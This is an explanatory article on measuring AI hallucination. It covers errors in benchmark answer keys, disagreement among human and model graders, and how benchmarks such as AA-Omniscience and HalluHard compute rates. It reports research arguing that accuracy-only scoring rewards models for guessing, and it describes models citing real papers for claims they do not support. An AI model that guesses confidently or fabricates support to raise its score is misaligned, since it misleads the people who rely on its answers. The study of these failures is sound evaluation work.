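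After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics questions rose from 47% to 79%. The removal of 86 of the 202 questions could account for the whole increase. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them would by itself have raised its average to about 82% on the remaining 116.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct worked solution. *HLE-Verified* (2026) separately assesses the question, answer and worked solution for a problematic subset of Humanity's Last Exam. About half of the answers in that subset were fully valid, and invalid solutions outnumbered valid ones.

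### When the model corrects the expert

The arithmetic implies that most of the wrong marks a very accurate model gets will come from errors in the answer key. Something close to this has happened in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, with answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right.

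The model's final score was 49 out of 50, but the initial marking had it wrong on several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model. They don't say how many solutions were corrected. If there were three, the model would have scored 46 out of 50 on the original key, and three of its four wrong marks would have been due to errors in the key.

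Even the remaining failure is debatable. The problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five models solved it, but the intended solution relies partly on a play on the terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues found two other questions that did not specify a convention, and they changed the answer key to accept the models' choices.

It seems unlikely that the specialists were just deferring to a model that sounded confident in all of these cases, because a specialist can check a calculation line by line and find the mistake. It is harder to say how independent the original solutions were, since some contributors had used AI tools to work them out. A model and an answer key that rely on similar tools could share an error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

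Even an established competition can have errors in its problems or official solutions. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a test on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Before the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the problems and official solutions and found a few errors, which human evaluation confirmed. Nobody appears to have publicly reported them before. When a strong model disagrees with the answer key, it now makes sense to check both the model's answer and the key.

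### One person's biography

People hardly need a reference source to check statements about their own lives. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known, and he has no known namesakes, so a mistake can't be explained by the model having described someone else. Adam Kalai's question about his own dissertation works the same way.

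Of the 33 models whose results Monperrus lists, 13 made no errors, Gemini 3 Pro made 4 and Grok 4 made 9. Some models gave him the wrong birth year, a doctorate from the wrong university or prizes he never won. An outside checker could easily miss such plausible errors. An unpublished postdoctoral position, for instance, might leave no trace on the web, but Monperrus knows whether he held it.

Monperrus calls this ground truth perfect. It is probably as good as an answer key can be, though people do misremember dates. But the test has only one subject, one prompt and one judge, and it counts errors without dividing them by the number of claims. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, had at least ten errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. A brief reply has fewer facts to get wrong, so a count of zero may reflect caution or brevity more than knowledge.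 Another model replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true, though the reply is useless as a biography.

The test is also hard to repeat because the paper gives the correct birth year, university and thesis supervisor, and later models may train on it. A larger version would need many people willing to read dozens of accounts of their own lives.

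### Worlds built by a program

The remaining approach is to invent the facts. *HalluWorld* (May 2026) applies the unified definition of hallucination to invented worlds in which a computer tracks the complete state. The model receives a description of part of a world and answers questions about it, and a program checks the answers.

Its designers built three kinds of world:

- The gridworlds are simple game maps with objects, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. There are 33 levels and 839 questions. Some levels contain signs that contradict what the model can observe, and the rule is that observation wins.
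- The chess questions start from real puzzles, but the program plays 14 random legal moves before asking anything, so the model can't rely on a position it remembers. A chess engine supplies the answers.
- The terminal questions use records of a software agent working on a Linux computer. There are 529 of them, drawn from 110 programming tasks.

Each world has questions about what is directly visible (perception), what was visible earlier (memory) and what an action would cause. Compound questions combine several pieces of evidence. The gridworlds and terminal tasks also include questions that test whether the model recognizes when it can't determine the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company has since succeeded with GPT-6, had the lowest overall error rate in all three worlds. These are its wrong answers as a share of the questions in each category:

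| Type of question | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Perception | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Limits of the evidence | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The model almost never misreads what it is shown. In the gridworld, it has trouble predicting what will happen next, such as which tiles a flood will leave passable. In the terminal, it does well on cause and effect but gives a definite answer to almost a quarter of the questions that test the limits of the evidence. The gridworld's overall rate of 5.0% doesn't show these differences, and it depends on how many questions of each type the designers wrote. With a different mix, the same model's overall rate could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 25.3%.

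Because the designers control the world, they can change one thing at a time, which would be hard to do with questions about real people and places. In one gridworld level, adding a notice board that accurately stated the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0%. Letting the same model reason at length before answering raised its error rate on cause-and-effect questions from 20.1% to 25.2%.

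The answer key is less reliable for the terminal tasks, because a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the questions and answers from records of how the files had changed. It also rated its own questions, and the designers kept those it rated fully answerable and difficult. A program scores replies by comparing them with GPT-5.4's answers, so if GPT-5.4 misread a record, the key is wrong. The 23.1% is therefore less certain than the gridworld figures.

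Tests set in an artificial world can't measure how often models make false statements about the real one, even if the artificial world is flawless. Each question supplies the facts, so a model has to read and reason about them but doesn't have to recall who ran a company in 2011 or the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. *HalluWorld*'s definition counts a wrong prediction about a flood as a hallucination, but many people would call it a reasoning mistake.

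## Who decides when annotators, graders or sources disagree?

A program can check statements about an invented world against a complete set of facts, but statements about the real world need a judge. That judge may be a person who reads the answer, a model that grades it, or whoever wrote the web page that both of them consult. Judges often disagree, sometimes because one has missed something and sometimes because both positions are defensible, but the test still has to produce a score.

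### People who read the same text

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, went looking for hard cases. They took summaries by ten language models, all of them now old, and chose source passages whose summaries divided the automatic hallucination detectors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, compared 660 summaries with their sources. At least two people read each summary, and they could mark any part of it with one of three labels:

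- "Unwanted" is for a clear hallucination that a reader would object to.
- "Benign" is for a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, because common knowledge or logic supports it.
- "Questionable" is for a passage that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

A summary with no marks counted as consistent, and one with several marks took the worst of them. The hallucination rate then depends heavily on which labels count. These are shares of each model's summaries in the benchmark:

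| Labels counted as hallucinations | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 52% | 54% | 62% |
| All three | 66% | 62% | 84% |

With all three labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo overtakes GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to seventh among the ten models. The rates are this high because Bao and colleagues picked difficult material. The best automatic detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection also explains part of the low accuracy, since detectors that disagree about a case can't all be right.

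How often two annotators agree is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose two people label the same 100 answers, and each calls 90 of them fine:

| | Second annotator: fine | Second annotator: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: fine | 85 | 5 |
| First annotator: hallucination | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds good. But two people who each labeled 90% of the answers "fine" at random would also agree on most of them. They would both say "fine" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "hallucination" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

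κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa here is only 0.44, despite 90% agreement, because when one annotator flags a hallucination, the other agrees only half the time. The two human annotators in the grading experiment by Valjakka and colleagues also agreed on about 90% of answers, but their kappa was 0.81. Nearly half of those answers contained hallucinations, so chance would have produced agreement only about half the time.

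Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also works with more than two annotators. When their annotators worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. The annotators then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement rose a lot, which suggests that many of the early disagreements were oversights. After the discussion, alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and "benign" counted as consistent, so even specialists who had discussed their differences did not agree well on which cases were borderline.

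### Medical experts

A more recent study, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), shows how much a single reader can miss. Cecil and Freedman collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The first annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, checked the answers in sections of roughly a paragraph. Of the 1,741 sections that made a factual claim and had at least two annotators, the annotators disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in just 6.

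These chatbots would have looked almost flawless if an error had counted only when the annotators unanimously agreed on it. But Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 search for errors. They collected 834 sections where the annotators disagreed or something else suggested a problem, and sent them to a second set of judges, some medical experts and some professional fact-checkers. These judges confirmed errors in most of the sections. A first-round annotator had caught only 21% of the errors identified by the medical experts.

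The first annotators' ratings of whole answers were no more reliable. Most of the longer answers they had rated fully accurate turned out to contain at least one section with an error.

Two medical experts judged 114 of the pooled sections. Both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they split on 22. They agreed on 81% of the sections, but alpha is only 0.05. Alpha is low because the experts saw only suspicious sections and found errors in 89% of them, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. The low alpha doesn't mean the experts were guessing, but the sample has too few sections that either expert considered correct to measure how well experts tell good sections from bad ones.

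Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Cases where only the medical expert saw an error were about twice as common as cases where only the fact-checker did. The fact-checkers had to find published evidence, while the experts could also draw on clinical experience, and Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts may have noticed nuances that the fact-checkers could not. Some experts may also have been wrong. The experts said they needed more research in 12% of their judgments, and they read the earlier annotators' comments before deciding, which may have swayed them.

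*DeepFact* (2026) concludes that experts are unreliable at labeling claims in long AI-written research reports about their own field. It replaces the fixed answer key with consensus labels that any human or model can challenge, and a label changes if the challenger has stronger evidence.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Human checking is slow and expensive, so most evaluators use a model to grade answers. Grading is fairly simple when the answer is a name and the grader has the answer key. But a biography of several paragraphs might contain fifty claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text would give little information.

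Two methods from 2023 and 2024 set the pattern for grading such texts. FActScore, by Sewon Min and colleagues, uses a language model to break a biography into short claims, retrieves passages about the person from Wikipedia, and checks whether they support each claim. The score is the share of supported claims. SAFE, from a group at Google DeepMind, uses web search instead. Suppose a model writes, "Tim Cook joined Apple in 1998. He became chief executive in 2011 and had studied at Stanford." SAFE first splits this into three claims and rewrites them to stand alone, so that "He became chief executive" becomes "Tim Cook became chief executive of Apple." It drops any claim that is irrelevant to the question. A language model then writes search queries for each remaining claim and judges whether the results support it. Cook studied at Auburn and Duke, so two of the three claims are supported.

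Grading an answer claim by claim shows where it goes wrong, which a single verdict does not. But Valjakka and colleagues point out that using smaller units doesn't settle whether an unsupported claim counts as an error. A score based on the share of supported claims also rewards a model for writing very little.

### How often model graders are wrong

In most recent checks, model graders disagree with people on roughly one verdict in ten. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its grader correctly judged 92% of claims in short answers and 94% in long ones. *CrossHallu* (2026), which tests Arabic and English answers, found 91% agreement between GPT-4o and a bilingual expert who could not see the model's verdicts.

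On this task, the best model graders disagreed with a human annotator only slightly more often than two people disagreed with each other. Under the rule that counted only contradictions and false details, GPT-5.4 disagreed with Valjakka and colleagues' annotator on 123 of 900 answers (14%), and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 112 (12%). Two people disagreed on about 10% of a smaller sample.

A grader can also estimate the overall hallucination rate accurately while misjudging many individual answers. Claude Opus 4.7 put the rate at 44%, almost the same as the annotator's 45%, because the 54 answers it flagged and the annotator accepted nearly cancel out the 58 it accepted and the annotator flagged. Its verdicts are good enough for estimating a rate but not for deciding which answers to correct.

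Grading errors are worse for a benchmark when they mostly go one way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about legislation, a model graded GPT-4o's answers and matched human raters 88% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the humans accepted an answer that the grader rejected, often because the answer was true but not specific enough. The humans marked 28% of the answers wrong, and the grader marked 38% wrong.

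An evaluator who has human labels for a sample can correct for this. Let *h* be the true share of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The measured rate *q* is then

*q* = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*), which gives *h* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The legal grader caught 97% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Applying the formula with those rates to the measured 38% gives the humans' 28%. Like errors in the answer key, this bias matters more as models improve. If a better model got only 5% of the questions wrong, the same grader would report 19%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the human labels. Because *s* and *f* may change when a new model writes in a different style, the evaluator should measure them again for each model.

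The grader's instructions also matter. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared two GPT-4o graders that differed only in their prompt and in how a program extracted their verdicts. On long factual answers, one agreed with the ground truth 63% of the time and the other 78%. Graders with fact-checking tools matched the ground truth better than human annotators did. Fatigue and time limits may explain some of the human errors, and other work suggests that people notice fewer errors when an answer sounds assertive.

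Cecil and Freedman's study shows how human labels can make a good grader look useless. Of the hundreds of sections that GPT-5 flagged, only 2% were flagged correctly according to the first annotators' unanimous verdicts, but 90% were according to the labels after the medical experts' review. GPT-5 also found 71% of the errors that the experts confirmed and 80% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed, far more than any one annotator did. The 71% and 80% figures are probably too high, because sections were chosen for review partly because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the experts would usually not have seen an error that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed.

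### Do graders share the models' blind spots?

If three graders each make mistakes on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. But when the graders are language models, their mistakes may well coincide, because language models train on much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are old, but the higher match rate among more accurate models is a reason to doubt that the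 problem has gone away in newer graders.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A model that gave the same wrong answer as the grader was marked correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the grader got scores that were too low, because their right answers were marked wrong whenever the grader's answer was wrong.

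That is a worst case, since the grader had only its own knowledge to rely on. Shared false beliefs affect a grader much less when it has a reliable answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, while those that rely only on the reference inherit its gaps.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model graders on 1,000 items. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

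*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, *n* is about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the confusions on those items came from graders who saw a contradiction that was not there.

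Different kinds of graders can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at the mistakes that a cheaper type of grader made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language models repeated those wrong verdicts 56% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if the errors were unrelated. Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and an evaluator still needs some human labels or an outside source to check them.

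### When the sources conflict

Human and model graders both need sources to check answers against, but sources on public affairs may be outdated, incomplete or contradictory. In such cases Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, relies on the judgment of its own staff. According to its paper *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity applies the same editorial standards to chatbot answers as to claims by public figures.

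The benchmark grew out of an earlier trial. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. OpenAI objected that the trial did not use the ordinary ChatGPT product and that its prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. In the replies Full Fact published, neither company disputed what the true answers were.

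For the benchmark itself, which Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes, the staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answers, and its staff annotated the replies by hand on five criteria:

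- Factuality covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence.
- Transparency covers sources, uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion.
- Timeliness is about whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes that it may not be.
- Consistency is about getting materially the same answer on different days and with different wording.
- Civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

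In the first results, the chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive topics, but some presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer can be correct for most readers but mislead someone in Cardiff. In a handful of cases, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

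Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, so a critic can challenge a particular answer instead of having to trust the organization. Asking a question seventy times shows how stable the replies are, but the sample is still only 22 questions. A chatbot with search may also find the benchmark answers, and its later scores would then partly measure whether it had found them. In the earlier trial, several chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published an article, often citing it.

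Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a way to apply expert judgment to far more answers by adjusting model graders until their verdicts match those of the company's experts on news topics. It reports that about 30% of the chatbot answers contained at least one verifiable error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. These figures are the company's own, and they depend on how closely the graders match the verdicts experts would have given on answers that no expert has read.

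### Scoring an answer that reports a dispute

A single answer key works badly when sources disagree. For the SimpleQA question about Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve, the best reply would probably give both published dates and mention the conflict. A strict grader with only one date in the key might mark that reply wrong for including the other. Benchmark designers usually delete such questions, so their benchmarks don't test whether a model can report a disagreement.

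Political questions are harder to delete, because a test of public information is meant to cover them. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* tests the free versions of eight chatbots on sensitive subjects in 15 countries. Experts give each description separate scores for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. An answer can therefore earn credit for balance by setting out both sides of a dispute and still lose marks for factuality if it gets a date or quotation wrong. Full Fact's criteria also treat balance and accuracy separately.

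Even with separate scores, somebody has to decide whether a question is really open. A careless scorer might consider a chatbot balanced for presenting a well-established fact as one side of a debate, or partisan for stating it plainly. An expert from the country in question can probably judge this better than a general grader, but experts on political subjects have their own views.

### Noise to remove, or a dispute to record?

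Many benchmark designers assume that a factual question has one right answer and that disagreement comes from careless or poorly informed judges. There is good evidence for this when judges have a reliable reference to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who were given verified answers and supporting evidence had a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models, though two people using the same faulty answer key would also agree on its mistakes. The effect of discussion in *FaithBench* also supports the assumption, as do the medical errors that most first readers missed and later judges confirmed. In these cases, averaging the original opinions would have preserved mistakes that better evidence could correct.

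The other position is that some disagreement is real, and that forcing a single label discards information. Agreement tends to fall as the judgment requires more interpretation. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.92 between experts and reviewers on whether an answer contains a hallucination, but 0.80 on which type it is. Kappa was 0.66 for statements about local law in *Place Matters* (2025). *LongRecall* (2025) found that people and model graders often disagreed about how complete an answer must be, with people accepting partial coverage that the models rejected. More evidence would not resolve that kind of dispute, because graders can agree on every fact and still apply different standards to an answer.

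Both positions are right about some questions, and evaluators can often tell which applies by showing the judges each other's evidence and asking again. If one judge says "I missed that," the disagreement was noise, and the label should change. If both have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the label should probably record the disagreement. This takes more time than a majority vote, and a confident judge may persuade a correct one to change their verdict, so it helps to keep the original verdicts.

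Recording disagreement also causes problems. Judges tend to disagree about what belongs in a middle category such as "questionable". When judges split on a section, Cecil and Freedman instead label it with the fraction who found an error, so one vote out of three counts as 0.33. But they concede that they can't tell from their data whether a split reflects a real difference of opinion or someone clicking the wrong button. Fractional labels can also hide how much is in dispute. Suppose the judges all find an error in 10 of 100 answers and split evenly on another 20. Fractional labels give a hallucination rate of 20%, the same as if the judges had all agreed on 20 errors. Reporting a range of 10% to 30% would show the difference.

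## Why do benchmarks give the same model different hallucination rates?

Two evaluators can grade every answer the same way and still report very different hallucination rates if they divide by different totals. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model up to then, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the benchmark divides them by different totals.

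### Three totals for the same answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. As of April 2026, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources, according to the benchmark's results page (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). In the paper *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report filtering the questions to keep them hard for leading models. Models must answer from stored knowledge, without search.

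Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

This formula excludes the questions a model answered correctly and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

The figures of 57% and 86% come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly. Of the remaining 43, it got 86%, or about 37, wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 6. These counts match the benchmark's main score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 20, which is 57 − 37.

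Those 37 wrong answers are 37% of all questions, 39% of the 94 questions the model attempted, or 86% of the 43 it didn't get right. More generally, if *a* is a model's accuracy and *h* is its rate on AA-Omniscience, its wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions and *h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)) of attempted ones. (This treats partial answers as not attempted, which makes only a small difference here.)

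These totals are easy to mix up. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The actual ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65. The model's score also rules out 1.51, because a score above zero means it gave more correct answers than wrong ones.

Leaving correct answers out of the total is useful because easy questions then don't lower the rate. Suppose Artificial Analysis added 100 easy questions, and GPT-5.5 got them all right. Its 37 wrong answers would be about 19% of all questions and of attempted ones, although the model would still guess just as often when it lacked the answer. The rate on AA-Omniscience would stay at 86%.

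The drawback is that a model's rate can get worse when it learns more. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. It got 20 wrong out of the 60 it didn't answer correctly, so its rate is 33%. If a new version learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 20 out of 40, or 50%, even though it gives the same 20 wrong answers.

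Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. But the number of wrong answers per 100 questions rose only from 22 to 24, and the extra correct answers offset the extra wrong ones, so the two models' main scores were level.

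A model with very little knowledge can also get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page that month, at 1%. This is one reason to read the rate together with accuracy. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it named the combined score, not the hallucination rate, as its key metric.

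### Which model hallucinates less?

The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev) used these rates to argue that very large models are bad at admitting ignorance. It listed GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai) at 28%, Claude Fable 5 at 48% and GPT-5.5 at 86%, and concluded that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2.

The figure for GLM-5.2 matches Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), which gives an accuracy of 25.1% and a hallucination rate of 28.1%. The figure for Fable 5 is less certain. The Decoder reported 55% when the model came out, and Artificial Analysis gave 63.6% in September. Different settings may explain some of the gap, because Artificial Analysis tests the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. Some answers also came from Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic can pass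 questions that trigger its safety filters. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks.

The table uses the September figure for Fable 5 because Artificial Analysis published an accuracy figure with it. The first three rows show the number of answers per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 65 | 25 |
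| Wrong | 37 | 22 | 21 |
| Declined or partly answered | 6 | 13 | 54 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 39% | 25% | 46% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 64% | 28% |

GLM-5.2 has by far the lowest rate in the last row and the highest in the row above it. It declines more than half of the questions, but when it answers, it is wrong almost half the time. Fable 5 attempts most questions and gets about three-quarters of those right. With the blog's 48% and the same accuracy, about 20% of Fable 5's attempted answers would be wrong, which would widen its gap with GLM-5.2. Although GPT-5.5 supposedly hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, it gives fewer than twice as many wrong answers and is more reliable when it answers.

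The figures in the last row are also based on different questions. GLM-5.2's rate covers the 75 out of every 100 questions that it didn't answer correctly. Fable 5's covers only 35 out of every 100, and those are probably harder on average.

The share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong is the most useful figure for someone who has just received an answer, because it indicates how likely that answer is to be wrong. The rate on AA-Omniscience is more useful to a company that will often ask questions the model can't answer correctly and needs it to decline to answer them.

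### Counting claims in long answers

Evaluators usually grade long answers claim by claim, so the hallucination rate needs a different denominator. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, for three turns in all. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

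For the first three subjects, a language model extracts cited claims. The grader searches the web for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is incorrect or does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge." The paper exists, but the benchmark requires answers that do not change over time. A grader that receives only short extracts from search results, as SAFE does, could easily miss an error like this.

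The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the grader could check. A model that declines to answer makes no claims, so the rate leaves out abstentions. It is therefore closer to the share of attempted questions answered wrongly than to the rate on AA-Omniscience. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions per subject and took at most five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per subject.

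The benchmark scores programming by the reply instead of by the claim, because a function that looks invented may have been defined earlier in the same reply. The grader reads the whole reply and marks it as a hallucination if it installs or imports a package that does not exist, or calls an invented function. This is harsher than scoring each call separately. If a model invented 3% of its calls at random, about 26% of its replies with ten calls would count as hallucinations. The benchmark's headline figure is a plain average over the four subjects, so it combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply.

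These are some of the results without web search:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 68% | 91% | 91% | 59% | 77% |

The results predate GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 but include an earlier model from each developer. The earlier GLM model does worse than the earlier Claude model in all four subjects. This is the order expected from the share of attempted questions, and the opposite of the order on AA-Omniscience. It doesn't prove that the total is the reason for the reversal, because the models and tasks also differ.

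On research questions, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't contain it, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Without search, a model has to remember both a finding and where it was published, often for obscure papers. For Claude Opus 4.5, 39% of the citations in research answers failed the first check, while 84% of the claims failed the check on content. The model usually cited a real paper for something the paper didn't support.

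The choice of topics affects the hallucination rate at least as much as the method of counting. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 family models had a rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web browsing. On HalluHard, the original GPT-5 models had rates between 65% and 85% without search.

The grader adds some uncertainty. It agreed with two human annotators on 97% of verdicts about whether a citation was correct, but on only 88% of verdicts about content. The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the content verdicts. This comparison covered just over 120 claims, all from research answers.

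### The same test under different conditions

Even on a single benchmark, a model's hallucination rate depends on how the evaluator runs the model. On the legal questions in HalluHard, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with reasoning switched off, and 29%, 34% and 26% with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. More reasoning can lower the rate, but it also tends to produce longer answers with more claims that can be wrong.

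Hallucination rates also change over the course of a conversation, which a single-turn benchmark can't measure. On the three subjects with citations, rates rose in later turns, and Fan and colleagues think this is because models build on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the questions became narrower.

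Finally, models abstain much more often when a question calls for a short answer. Fan and colleagues studied this with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A test built on invented names, like the one with the fictional animal in *HalluLens*, could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is about real but little-known facts.

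### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The way evaluators score abstention may also affect how often models hallucinate in the first place, because developers use benchmark scores to decide which models and training methods to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of whom did the work at OpenAI, make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They argue that pretraining also pushes models toward errors, for statistical reasons.

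The main argument is that guessing raises a model's expected score on every test that marks answers as simply right or wrong, as in the birthday example. A technique that makes a model abstain when it is unsure will usually lower its accuracy a little, so a developer who compares models by accuracy will reject the technique.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader following the instructions might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair answer containing made-up facts 5 or 6. They conclude that a few separate hallucination tests can't do much to discourage guessing while the main benchmarks reward it.

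They are also skeptical of calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which Humanity's Last Exam reports as well. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

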